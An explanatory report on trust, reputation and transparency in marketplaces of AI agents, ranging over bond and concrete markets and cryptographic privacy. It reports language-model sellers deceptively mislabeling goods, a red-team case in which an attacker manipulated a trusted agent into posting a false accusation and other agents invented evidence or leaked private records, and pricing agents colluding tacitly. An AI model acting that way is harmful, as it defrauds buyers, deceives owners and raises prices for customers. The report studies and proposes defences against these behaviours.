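The sellers' actual trades were less extreme. About 26% of the units they listed were low-quality products advertised as high-quality, and they reset their identities about 11 times per ten-seller market. Their written reasoning involved deception more often in the last three rounds.

Buyers in this market bought everything on offer, so bad ratings did not reduce a seller's sales. With $18 to spend each round, a seller could make $54 by mislabeling nine cheap products, compared with $16 by honestly selling four high-quality ones. A seller that cared only about profit would therefore have cheated in every round, not just the last. The models cheated without being told to, but much less than their instructions and incentives encouraged.

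### Borrowing another agent's good name

An attacker with no reputation of its own can gain trust by getting a respected agent to speak for it. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had been posting, trading and sending messages for weeks. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5. They voted on each other's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools.

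In one test, the attacker manipulated a trusted agent into posting a false warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously. The attacker then prompted a few others to upvote the post and comment on it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted it. Some agents invented supporting details, such as that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent received more downvotes than upvotes for calling the discussion a witch hunt.

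The attacker never posted anything, and nothing in the visible activity led back to it. The owner of the trusted agent hadn't written or approved the accusation. A filter that counts only trusted reviewers would have let the accusation through, because it came from a trusted agent.

In another test, the attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. All three wrote to a victim about the same fictitious audit within eight seconds, and each suggested checking with the other two. One victim replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged private messages with, along with a summary of each conversation, timestamps and message counts. The attacker could use this record to profile the victim and its contacts.

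These are case studies, so they show what can happen but not how often it happens. Microsoft Research also saw a small share of agents adopt security habits that limited how far attacks spread.

Votes can be a poor guide even without a campaign to manipulate them. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), Chard, Ellerm and colleagues had a language model rate three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook. The ratings barely correlated with karma, the site's measure of popularity. The model's ratings may be wrong too, but a second model mostly agreed with them.

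### Scoring ratings more cautiously

Chard and colleagues built Cairn, a service where agents can look up and rate tools, data sources and other agents. It adjusts the Beta score in two ways. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, so an agent can't rely on old praise. Cairn also moves the score toward 0.5 when it has little evidence:

final score = *c* × Beta score + (1 − *c*) × 0.5, with *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3),

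where *n* is the total weight of the ratings after aging. One terrible rating therefore lowers a new agent only from 0.5 to 0.46. Eight perfect ratings raise it to 0.79, and it would take 22 on the same day to reach 0.9.

At the price of a review on Base, 22 fake reviews would cost six cents instead of two, and the attacker would have to keep adding more as the old ones counted for less. This kind of caution protects agents from a few unfair ratings but barely slows an attacker who can create accounts freely.

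Chard and colleagues support this with simulations, in which they modeled attackers on the classes in the 2009 survey and ran each test 100 times. Slander caused almost no false alarms while slanderers were a minority, but it made almost every honest agent look bad when they neared half of the raters. Similarly, Cairn could detect groups that praised each other only while those groups were outnumbered. On Base, flagged wallets made up 91% of reviewers, so a system with this weakness would probably have failed there.

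Cairn caught 95% of agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad, although their first victims would already have been harmed. Detection also depended on how agents chose partners. When they chose at random, Cairn identified essentially all the agents that always gave wrong answers. Its F1 score fell to 0.07 when agents refused to deal with anyone below a minimum score, because suspects then had too few dealings to produce the ratings that would expose them.

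### Making sellers stake money on their claims

A marketplace can also make cheating expensive. Lei and colleagues let sellers attach a warrant to a product, staking $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer who received something worse could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. A seller caught cheating lost $2 on the sale instead of making $6. If the probability of a challenge is *p*, a cheating seller can expect to earn 6 − 8*p* dollars, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale when *p* is more than one quarter.

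Warrants cut sales of mislabeled products from about 46 to 14 per market. But when the researchers told sellers that competitors were cutting prices, warrants only reduced these sales from 10 to 8. A warrant's penalty doesn't depend on future business, so in principle it works in the last round too. But someone has to be able to prove that the product was bad, which is easier for damp flour than for investment advice.

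### Limiting trust by who has paid whom

Requiring proof of payment would make fake reviews harder to produce, but *Anduin* (2026) points out that an attacker can send the same money around its own wallets. The system it proposes starts from the providers a buyer already pays, then follows payments outward to rate new ones. Fake accounts that pay only each other get no credit, so an attacker has to send money to businesses in the buyer's network to gain any.

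*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies a similar idea to payments. Suppose the bakery's agent has extended $500 of trust to a trucking company's agent, which has extended $300 to a mill. The bakery can pay the mill up to $300 through that chain, and the payment temporarily uses up the same amount of trust on both links. If the bakery is satisfied, the trust becomes available again and the bakery gains a direct link to the mill. If it isn't, that amount of trust disappears from both links.

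This limits what fake accounts can achieve. If honest agents have extended a total of $20 of trust to a fraudster's accounts, they can have at most $20 at risk with the fraudster at any moment, no matter how many more accounts the fraudster creates or how much those accounts trust each other. A newcomer can buy its first link from a designated trusted agent, but the nonrefundable fee equals the trust it receives, so cheating once would only recover the fee.

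Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 fake identities to their test networks. The money at risk stayed the same under AgentValve, but it grew in proportion to the number of identities under two simple scores, one that counted good reviews and one that added up reported payments. The researchers had already proved that the limit on the money at risk would hold, so the test mainly confirms that their software follows the design.

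AgentValve would block many honest payments today. In a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, it could approve at most half of 100 sample payments. For 44 of them, the two agents didn't have enough trust between them by any route. In larger and better-connected artificial networks, it approved nearly all payments when it could split each one across several routes. A payment between directly linked agents cost $0.04 to $0.21 in fees, about three times as much as an ordinary token transfer, and longer routes cost more.

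A malicious buyer can still slander honest agents by purchasing something through a chain of them and then complaining, which destroys trust along the chain. But slander is no longer almost free, because the buyer must first earn trust by paying honest sellers. With chains of up to 16 links, the buyer could destroy at most $15 of trust between honest agents for each dollar it had paid those sellers.

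The limit caps the money at risk at any one time, not total losses. A patient fraudster could earn more trust through honest sales and then cheat on a larger one. If buyers don't notice the fraud before the feedback deadline, the system restores the trust that the payment used, and the fraudster can cheat again.

AgentValve also creates a new record that profilers can use. Anyone can rebuild the whole network from the public ledger, including which agents trust each other, how much, and which payments ended in a complaint. A seller looking for customers who never complain would find this more useful than a list of reviews, because each entry refers to a real payment.

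## What do openness and secrecy each cost?

Keeping a record like AgentValve's private would hide it from dishonest sellers, but the few people who could still see it might profit at everyone else's expense. A recent result about shared trading algorithms covers both sides of this dilemma. In human markets, publishing trades saved US bond investors hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but publishing concrete prices in Denmark probably made concrete more expensive.

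### The CoinAlg Bind

*The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues, 2026) studies collective investment algorithms, or CoinAlgs, which trade for a whole group of investors. Examples include robo-advisers, which automatically manage ordinary people's savings, and, more recently, cryptocurrency funds run by AI agents. The ten largest robo-advisers held more than $350 billion in 2024. Most CoinAlgs keep their trading rules secret. The researchers argue that a CoinAlg must either give up fairness by keeping its rules secret, which lets insiders exploit the investors, or give up profit by making them public, which lets anyone exploit the investors.

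They define privacy as how badly outsiders predict the algorithm's trades. For each market situation, they compare the probabilities outsiders would assign to the algorithm's possible next trades with the true probabilities. The gap is the largest difference between the two for any set of trades, and privacy is the average gap across situations. If an algorithm is certain to buy and outsiders think it equally likely to buy or sell, the gap is 0.5. Even an algorithm that trades at random has no privacy if outsiders know the probability of each trade.

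The definition of fairness compares two hypothetical traders who can each place orders just before and just after the algorithm's. The insider can predict the algorithm's trades perfectly, while the outsider has only public information. The algorithm is fair if the outsider has a strategy that keeps the insider's chance of out-earning them by more than a chosen sum at or below a chosen probability.

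An algorithm is unfair if an insider can earn more from it than every outsider. The insider must know something the outsiders don't, so an unfair algorithm can't be fully transparent. Secrecy makes unfair profits possible but not certain, because some secrets are worthless to a trader. A fully open algorithm is fair in this sense, but investors still aren't safe, because everyone can exploit it equally.

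### When openness costs money

The cost of transparency is the profit an algorithm would make if it were secret, minus the profit it would make if it were open. Fábrega and colleagues calculated this cost for an algorithm that correctly predicts that a token's price will rise and faces an arbitrageur who wants to sandwich its purchase. The algorithm first chooses its order and a limit, which is the highest price at which the trade can start. The arbitrageur knows both and then decides how much to buy ahead of the algorithm.

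If the algorithm and the arbitrageur meet only once, openness costs nothing. The algorithm sets its price limit just above the current price, so any purchase made before it buys pushes the price past the limit and cancels the trade the arbitrageur hoped to profit from.

But a tight limit also makes the trade easy to block. In the pool from the earlier sandwich example, a purchase of about 10,000 USDC would raise the price by 1%. If the price fell back before the arbitrageur could sell, the arbitrageur would lose only about 50 USDC plus fees. An arbitrageur that meets the algorithm repeatedly can therefore threaten to block every future trade unless the algorithm loosens its limit enough to allow a profitable sandwich.

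The threat isn't believable by itself, because blocking a trade costs money and earns nothing. An arbitrageur whose demand had failed would do better to take whatever profit it could still get. Fábrega and colleagues therefore assume that the arbitrageur binds itself in advance to carry out the threat even at a loss, perhaps through a program on the blockchain that it can't switch off. With that assumption, they prove that in a simplified version of the game, the arbitrageur can force the algorithm to hand over part of its gain in every round.

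The payoffs in their proof imply that this part could be large. Suppose each trade yields $1,000, and the algorithm's owners value a dollar from the next trade at 90 cents today. If they refused to share, they would earn $1,000 once and nothing afterward. If they gave up $900 each time, they would keep $100 per trade indefinitely, which is also worth $1,000 to them today. The arbitrageur could therefore demand almost 90% of the gain.

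The assumption favors the arbitrageur, because only the arbitrageur can commit. If the owners could commit first to never loosening the limit, threatening them would achieve nothing. The model also represents all arbitrageurs as a single one. Several competing arbitrageurs might each wait for another to pay for the blocking, which would weaken the threat.

### Testing the cost on Uniswap data

Fábrega and colleagues then simulated attacks using market data from June 2024 to July 2025 on Uniswap, an exchange made up of automated market makers. Their algorithm knew future prices perfectly and sent its orders privately, so an attacker could only predict those orders. The attacker reduced the algorithm's profit in all 3,072 combinations of settings, which varied the tokens, starting balances and type of attack. The table shows example runs in which the algorithm traded ETH and USDC.

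| What the attacker knew | What the attacker did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole algorithm | Made the same trades one block earlier | Attacker earned about as much as the algorithm would have earned alone |
| The whole algorithm | Sandwiched its trades | Algorithm's profit fell 27.6% |
| The algorithm, but not its trading times | Bought early and waited for the trade | Attacker still made a substantial profit |
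| Whether the next trade would be a purchase or a sale, ten blocks ahead | Sandwiched it, assuming a 1% price change | Algorithm's profit fell 17.8% |

The attacker ignored trades that barely moved the price, because a sandwich in this market costs at least 0.1% of the attacker's stake in fees. The simulation may overstate the losses, since its algorithm knew future prices, which no real algorithm does, and one that is always right is unusually profitable to copy. But the simulation also left out any harm to the algorithm from the attacker's sales after each trade, so the losses could have been larger.

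These results assume that attackers know much more than they could learn from a shared history. In the model, an algorithm counts as transparent if anyone can run it, or query it without limit, to see what it would do in any situation. A record shows only what the algorithm did in the situations that came up. Fábrega and colleagues class several funds as private even though their trading histories are public, because outsiders can't see how the funds decide.

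The attacker in the last row of the table comes closest to what a profiler might achieve, but it was always given the correct direction and knew when the trade was due. Someone predicting from past trades would sometimes be wrong, so 17.8% probably overestimates what a record alone would cost. An agent running on a publicly available model with known instructions would be closer to the transparent case, because an attacker could run a copy of it.

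### Publishing bond trades

There is much better evidence on what happens when a market publishes completed trades. Investors in US corporate bonds mostly buy from and sell to dealers, and until 2002 they usually couldn't see what others had paid. That July, a system called TRACE began publishing the price and size of trades. It started with large, safe bonds and covered almost all corporate bonds by February 2005. Because it grew in stages, researchers could compare bonds whose trades had just become public with bonds whose trades were still private.

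*Corporate Bond Market Transparency and Transaction Costs* (Edwards, Harris and Piwowar, 2005) estimated that publishing bond trade prices cut customers' costs by about 5 cents per $100 traded. Investors traded about $2 trillion of bonds without published prices in 2003, so publishing every trade could save them at least $1 billion a year. The journal version, *Corporate Bond Market Transaction Costs and Transparency* (2007), used data up to January 2005 and also found that costs fell when publication began.

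Other estimates vary. Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2006), in *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds*, found that trading costs fell by about 50% for the first bonds that TRACE covered and by 20% for bonds it didn't yet cover. They attribute the second drop to published prices too, because the price of one bond helps investors value similar ones. A general fall in trading costs could explain some of it, although the result held after they adjusted for changes in interest rates and trading activity.

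The most complete study is *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design*, which Asquith, Covert and Pathak published in 2013 and later revised with data that let them follow individual dealers. They measured trading costs by what dealers earned when they bought a bond and sold the same amount within a week. Publication cut these costs by 18.5% per pair of trades, or about $605 million a year. Dealers' revenue fell by roughly $695 million a year, so most of the savings seem to have come from them.

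Companies that issue bonds may have gained as well. *Secondary Market Transparency and Corporate Bond Issuing Costs* (Brugler, Comerton-Forde and Martin, 2022) linked publication to a fall of 0.14 percentage points in the extra interest companies paid on new bonds, or $140,000 a year on a $100 million bond.

The savings had a downside. In the last group of bonds to join TRACE, mostly risky ones that seldom traded, the number of trades fell by 71.1%. Total volume didn't change significantly, because most of the lost trades were under $100,000. Regulators had expected small investors to trade more. *Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market* (Bessembinder and Maxwell, 2008) also reports critics' complaints that dealers had become reluctant to keep bonds in stock and no longer shared their research.

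A dealer that has just bought a large block of bonds has to resell it, and buyers who know about the purchase can bargain harder, much as the mill did with the bakery. Regulators therefore withheld or delayed some trade details. For trades above $1 million in risky bonds, or $5 million in safer ones, TRACE reported the size only as above the limit. Until January 2006, it also published large trades in the riskiest, least active bonds two or four business days late. Asquith and colleagues quote the economist Duffie, who wrote that when exact sizes are hidden, dealers worry less that the next counterparty will use their reservation price against them.

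### Publishing concrete prices

Denmark's Competition Council also expected openness to help customers. Producers of ready-mixed concrete published list prices but secretly gave individual builders discounts, often of more than a quarter. In October 1993, the council decided to publish what 18 plants actually charged for two grades of concrete, so that builders could shop around. It named each plant and published the figures with a lag of about three months.

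Instead, average prices for the two grades rose by 15% to 20% within a year, while inflation was 1% to 2% (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997, *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*). The clearest change was around Aarhus, the country's second-largest city. The council published its first figures in April 1994, and by July four plants there had raised their prices by 20% to 25%. Those prices had differed from their average by up to 30%, but they ended up within about 4% of it, and the largest discounts disappeared.

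The researchers considered several other explanations:

- **Demand.** Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete output in 1994 was still below its 1991 level.
- **Capacity.** When output had been more than 50% higher, in 1987, plants had used only about 41% of their production capacity and 62% of their delivery capacity.
- **Costs.** Wages and energy prices barely changed, and cement, the main ingredient, became cheaper.

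They concluded that publication had weakened competition. Consistent with that explanation, prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the figures covered only half the plants, and in northern Jutland, where plants already had few nearby rivals.

This evidence is still weaker than that from the bond studies. Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 and none from regions that the council left out, so they couldn't show what would have happened without publication. The four Aarhus plants also made up about 60% of the national figures by weight, so the main result depends heavily on one city. The council stopped publishing the prices in December 1996, after concluding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because they had risen.

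### How a record helps sellers keep prices high

Sellers who all charge a high price face a version of the problem that indirect reciprocity solves, because each can gain by undercutting the others. A concrete producer that secretly offers a discount wins the job, and its rivals may never learn why they lost it. If a shared record shows them the discount, they can respond by cutting their own prices, which makes the discount less worthwhile. The record then helps sellers cooperate to keep prices high at their customers' expense, even if they never meet or agree on anything.

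Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, modeled this with two sellers that both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, the other finds out with probability *ρ*, and both then charge the competitive price forever. Neither gains by undercutting if each values a dollar of profit next month at no less than

(*D* − *H*) / [(*D* − *H*) + *ρ*(*H* − *C*)]

of a dollar today. *H* is a seller's monthly profit when both charge the high price, *D* is its profit in a month when it undercuts, and *C* is its profit under competition.

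For example, two mills might each earn $10,000 a month at the high price, $15,000 by undercutting the other, and $6,000 under competition. If each always discovers the other's discounts, the high price can last if both value a dollar earned next month at 56 cents or more today. If they discover only one discount in ten, they must value it at 93 cents or more. A mill that needs cash or may soon close might value it at less than that.

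A shared record also has to be reliable. Albaek and colleagues argue that the concrete producers' trade association couldn't easily have done what the council did, because producers who gave secret discounts would have had a reason to misreport their prices. The council avoided this problem by using actual invoices. A public ledger of payments could serve sellers equally well, unless they refunded discounts outside the ledger. Albaek and colleagues also cite studies finding that US railroads charged more to carry grain after Congress made them disclose contract terms.

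But some of the Danish increase could have another cause. Once every builder can see a producer's largest discount, the producer may have to offer it to all of them, so it has a reason to stop giving discounts even if it ignores its rivals. The two effects are hard to separate with price data alone.

### AI agents that set prices

Keppo and colleagues tested their model on AI agents that set prices in a simulated market and were instructed to maximize long-term profit. With a small open model from DeepSeek, prices settled 22% above the competitive level when both agents could see each other's past prices, and 7% above it when only one could. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the figures were 57% and 42%.

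In one run, only one agent could see its rival's price history. It noticed that the rival kept charging about $1.60, and exploited this by settling on $1.55 to take some of the rival's customers. Shared access to the history helped both agents charge customers more.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, made more detailed changes to what the agents saw. They scored prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that would maximize the sellers' combined profit. When agents saw a full history, including their rival's prices, the score was about 1. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the score, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further. A shorter history didn't lower the score if it still showed every price. Results varied widely among the five runs of each setting,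 so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

Hiding prices doesn't guarantee competition. In another run, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices with one that could. The first agent learned from its own sales that customers kept buying from it at high prices, because its rival charged even more. It took 71% of the profit in the last third of the run. Prices were lower than when both agents could see each other's, but still well above the competitive level.

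### When publication helped and when it harmed

The bond and concrete records were both accurate accounts of completed sales, but they differed in several ways that could explain why customers gained from the bond records and probably lost from the concrete ones.

| | US corporate bonds | Danish concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Published details | Price and size of each trade, with the largest sizes hidden | Each plant's list price, average price and average of its five lowest prices |
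| Seller named | No | Yes |
| Who had lacked the information | Mainly customers | Customers and rival producers |
| Choice of sellers | Many dealers | Usually fewer than five plants within reach |
| Usual delay | 75 minutes or less | About three months |

Bond dealers already knew far more about prices than their customers did, so publishing prices mainly improved the customers' bargaining position. Concrete producers had known little more about each other's discounts than builders did. Publishing prices informed both sides, but the producers could make more use of the information because there were so few of them. No study varied these conditions separately, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

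Delaying the release of a record helps against some uses of it but not others. It protects a bond dealer who still has to resell a large block, or a trading agent partway through a series of orders. It did little for Danish builders, because the producers would still be competing with each other three months later.

In the flour marketplace, publishing recent sale prices without names would probably help buyers if they had dozens of mills to choose from. If only three mills could deliver to the bakery, publishing each mill's name and discounts could help the mills keep prices high.

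## How can a record stay useful while giving less away?

The flour marketplace can publish some information without publishing every offer, because strangers, investigators and exploiters need different information from its records.

| Reader | Detail needed | When | What the entries must be linked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger considering a deal | A score or a yes-or-no answer | Before the deal | The agent now offering to trade |
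| Investigator | Every action, in order | After something goes wrong | The agent and its owner |
| Exploiter | Offers, refusals, sizes and times | Before the target's next move | The target, or other agents running on the same model |

A stranger deciding whether to trust an agent needs much less detail about its past behavior than someone trying to exploit it, so a marketplace can cut detail from its records without losing much trust. But both need to know which entries belong to the same agent, so those links are much harder to give up.

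### Publishing later

A marketplace can wait a fixed time before releasing each entry. As with the bond and concrete records, the delay protects a series of deals in progress but not information that stays useful for longer. If the bakery's agent spreads an order over a week, a two-week delay would hide the early purchases until the order is complete, but the agent's habit of raising offers in steps of 5% may last for months.

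Delaying publication also helps cheats. If ratings appear two weeks late, a mill that makes 50 sales a week can ship damp flour to about 100 buyers before the first complaint appears. A marketplace could avoid much of this by publishing complaints at once and delaying only the records of offers and prices. It can't delay the records of payments on a public ledger, which everyone can see as soon as a block includes them.

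### Publishing less detail

A summary reveals less than a list, but frequent updates can still expose individual entries. Suppose the marketplace publishes only the bakery's average price, which is $450 a tonne after 20 purchases and $452 after 21. Anyone who saved the earlier figure can work out that the latest price was 21 × 452 − 20 × 450 = $492 a tonne. Updating the average only after every ten purchases would hide the individual prices better.

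The marketplace could also add random noise to the counts it publishes. Differential privacy, the guarantee that Rani applied to offers, gives a rule for how much. If one deal can change a count by at most 1, the marketplace draws the noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero with scale 1/*ε*. Adding or removing any one deal then changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most eᵋ. When *ε* is 0.5, that factor is about 1.65 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8.

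Noise of that size blurs the complaint rate by about 0.3 percentage points for a mill with 1,000 sales, but by 28 points for a mill with ten, which makes the rate useless. The protection therefore distorts the records of newcomers most, and they are the ones who most need a believable record. The guarantee also covers single deals, while a profiler usually wants the pattern across many. If the marketplace adds fresh noise to every update, an observer can average it out over time, as with noise in an agent's offers.

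Experiments by Zhu and colleagues and in CoopEval suggest that summaries can preserve cooperation, but neither study included an adversary trying to profile the agents. The claim that summaries reveal less about agents' strategies is therefore supported only by argument.

### Keeping the details for auditors

An investigator can rely on a private log if they can verify that nobody has rewritten it. When an agent finishes a job, its owner can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. After an incident, the owner gives the log to an auditor, who recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the published one. ERC-8004 reviews already have a field for a fingerprint, so a client could publish the fingerprint and keep the longer file private.

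An outsider may be able to guess a short file's contents from its fingerprint. If a file contained only a whole-dollar price between $400 and $600, an outsider could compute all 201 possible fingerprints and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the file before computing its fingerprint prevents this.

A fingerprint doesn't show that the log was complete or true when the owner made it. An independent party could keep its own copy of the agent's messages, but that copy would contain everything an exploiter wants, and keeping it secret would give insiders a chance to profit. The marketplace could require three of five auditors to combine their keys before anyone can open a log, which would stop one dishonest auditor but not three working together.

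Anthropic's search of its own transcripts is the best evidence that private logs can support a serious investigation. The search also showed the value of giving an outside evaluator access.

### The cost of cheap names

If the bakery's agent used a new name for every purchase, no mill could collect the records of its last twenty negotiations. But a mill that shipped damp flour could also change its name and return with a clean record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this freedom to change names harms everyone else.

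In their game, players are paired at random each round. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other loses 1. After every round, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

If players can't change their names, they can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, so cheating doesn't benefit them. But a player who can change names at will can cheat to gain a point, then return under a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer. Players could deter this by agreeing to stop all cooperation after a single offense, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

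A sturdier solution is to distrust newcomers. Veterans cooperate with each other but sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. The dues make starting again expensive enough that a veteran won't cheat and change its name. If a share *α* of the players leaves each round, the average payoff in a large group with very few mistakes is

1 − *α*/(2 − *α*),

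compared with 1 under full cooperation. When a tenth of the players leave each round, the average is about 0.95, and veterans have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does significantly better.

Anyone who changes names to protect their privacy faces a much larger penalty than the small average loss suggests. By the same formulas, a veteran earns about 1.06 points a round, while an honest player who took a new name every round would lose about 0.05.

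Dues in real markets can be milder. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the person without a reputation had to send a card first. eBay buyers paid John Swanson 8% more when he sold under his established name than under his new ones, and that difference can also be seen as dues on the new names.

A market could charge an entry fee instead. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out honest traders who have little money or plan to make only a few deals. Returning the fees to traders would reduce that burden, but could encourage some to stay just to collect the payments.

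### One name per owner

Friedman and Resnick's solution is to give each person one permanent name per market without letting anyone connect the name to the person. They explain it with envelopes and carbon paper. For the flour market, it would work like this:

1. The bakery writes its chosen market name on a letter, seals the letter in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with its legal name.
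2. A registrar checks that the bakery hasn't applied before and signs the sealed envelope. The carbon paper copies the registrar's signature onto the letter.
3. The bakery opens the envelope and shows the signed letter to the mills.

The registrar knows that the bakery has a name, but not which name. Computers can do the same with a blind signature. As a toy example, suppose the registrar signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and dividing by 33. The remainder should be the original number.

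The bakery wants a signature on the number 5 without revealing it. It picks 2 at random, multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 7. The registrar signs 7 and gets 28. The bakery divides 28 by 2 to get 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The registrar saw only 7 and 28. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that outsiders can't work out the secret power the registrar uses to sign.

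This scheme needs a registrar that can verify legal identities and will refuse to issue extra names. Applicants also have to wait a random time before using their names, or the registrar could match each new name to its latest applicant. Ford and Strauss instead proposed enforcing one name per person through in-person gatherings they called pseudonym parties. Either way, the limit has to apply to owners, since one owner can create any number of agents. Owners could still sell or rent out their names.

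A single name also gives the bakery only limited protection. A mill can study that name's last twenty negotiations and use what it learns the next time the name appears, without finding out who owns it. The bakery gains protection mainly across markets, because mills can't connect its flour purchases with its dealings in sugar or insurance. Even that protection fails if payment details or the timing of the agent's actions link the names.

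### Proving a fact without showing the record

To prevent profiling within a market, the agent would have to prove that its record is good without showing the record or a name others could recognize later. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose Ann wants to convince Bob, who is color-blind, that one of two balls is red and the other green. Bob holds them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she could only guess, and would have about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, Bob is convinced that the colors differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

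An anonymous credential combines this kind of proof with a signed record. After each purchase, the marketplace could sign an updated tally for the bakery, showing, for example, 60 deliveries paid for and no missed payments. The bakery's agent could then prove to a mill that it holds a signed tally with at least 50 payments and none missed. The mill wouldn't see the tally itself or any lasting name, so two mills that compared their records couldn't tell that they had dealt with the same buyer.

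This largely resolves the conflict that Friedman and Resnick identified, because an honest agent can stay anonymous without being treated as a newcomer every time. But several details have to be right:

- **Missing entries.** If the bakery held a separate certificate for each deal, it could leave out the bad ones. A running tally prevents this, as long as it carries a recent date so that the bakery can't keep using an old one.
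- **Fresh starts.** A buyer that missed a payment could abandon its tally and open another. The marketplace still has to limit each owner to one tally or make newcomers pay dues.
- **Repeated questions.** If mills could ask the agent to prove whether its limit was above any figure they chose, eight answers would be enough to find a limit between $400 and $600 to the nearest dollar. The marketplace should therefore fix the questions in advance.

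The marketplace still sees every deal, so the bakery has to trust it. Investigators would also need a way to link an anonymous buyer to its owner, and whoever held that ability could misuse it.

Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of 13 standards specific to AI agents were final, although developers often use drafts. They also describe ERC-8126, which would let agents register with several layers of checks and use zero-knowledge proofs to protect private information. The case for anonymous credentials, including the ACTA design for ERC-8004, rests on mathematics and design, not on measured savings.

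### Private channels for pending orders

Pending orders need separate protection. A private channel sends an order directly to the parties that assemble blocks, so the order never enters the public pool. In *Sandwiched and Silent*, Davide Mancino and Davide Rezzoli found that the private share of Ethereum transactions rose from 32% in November 2024 to 50% in February 2025. About 37% of traders switched to a private channel within 60 days of their first sandwich attack in the public pool, compared with 54% of those attacked seven times.

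Mancino and Rezzoli found 2,932 attacks on private orders in two months, which shows that these channels leak, and 117,581 attacks on public orders in the same period. Their counts work out to about one victim for every 30 public token swaps and one for every 2,800 private ones. Some of this gap may exist because private orders come from more skilled traders or are harder to attack for other reasons, but it is so large that private channels probably prevent many attacks.

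The true number of private attacks may be even lower. Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer, partly because outages in a data source had made some public orders look private.

Private channels can leak information because many of them auction the right to trade just after a user's order and give the user part of the proceeds. To attract bids, they have to reveal something about the order. One auction, MEV-Share, publishes selected details and a scrambled identifier for each order. Another, MEVBlocker, mixes real orders with decoys and hides sensitive details such as the worst price a trader will accept. A bidder who watches both can scramble MEVBlocker's identifiers in the same way and look for matches. A match shows that the order is real and lets the bidder combine the details from both sources.

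Heimbach and colleagues traced 63% of the victims of attempted attacks on private orders to at least one auction. Of the traced victims, 28% had appeared in both MEV-Share and MEVBlocker, and 62% had appeared in Blink, a third service that shows approved bidders the whole order. These figures don't prove where the attackers got their information, but they suggest that disclosures that are safe separately can be dangerous together. The same applies to records of completed deals. For example, adding noise to a marketplace's published prices would protect nobody if a public ledger showed the exact payments.

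Private orders can also become public by accident. When Ethereum discards a block that arrived too late, others may already have seen the orders inside it. Bots attacked 2,875 of these orders when later blocks included them.

### Encrypted pools

In an encrypted pool, the sender encrypts the order, and block producers fix its place in the queue before anyone can read it. Keyholders then release the key, which typically requires a minimum number of them, such as seven out of ten, to cooperate, so one keyholder can't read orders early.

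Seven who colluded could still do so. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) compares how much different designs would then expose. If the group uses one long-lived key, a single leak can open all later orders. In Shutter, an early design, enough leaked key shares would open every batch until the group next generated its long-term keys. A design that ties each share to one batch and keeps the shares in modules the operators can revoke limits the damage to that batch.

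An encrypted order may also leave clues, such as its approximate size. Lin, Li and Lai (2026), in *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?*, calculated which clues make a sandwich attack profitable. They assumed that the attacker knows which tokens the agent is trading, in which direction, and how much slippage it allows, meaning how far its purchase can fall short of the expected amount. If the attacker also knows that the order is at least *ℓ*, it can guarantee itself a profit before costs of

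*τℓ*(*X* + *ℓ*) / (*X* + *τℓ*),

where *X* is the pool's balance of the token the agent is spending and *τ* is the slippage it allows.

In the earlier example, the pool held 2,000,000 USDC and the agent allowed 1% slippage. An attacker who knew only that the order was at least 100,000 USDC could guarantee a profit of about 1,050 USDC, the same as if it knew the order was exactly that size. If it knew only that the order was at least 10,000 USDC, it could guarantee about 100 USDC. If it knew only an upper limit, it could not guarantee any profit. The lower limit matters because buying ahead of an order harms a small order proportionally more than a large one, so the smallest possible order determines how far the attacker can raise the price without causing the trade to be canceled.

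A shared history can supply this clue. If an agent's last fifty purchases were all above 50,000 USDC, an attacker who knew that the agent had an order in the pool could guess that it was also above 50,000 USDC, without breaking the encryption. The guess might be wrong, but Lin and colleagues show that an attack can be profitable on average even when no profit is guaranteed. They also prove that if the attacker doesn't know whether the agent is buying or selling, no single opening trade gets ahead of both possibilities. An agent loses that protection too if its record shows that it always buys.

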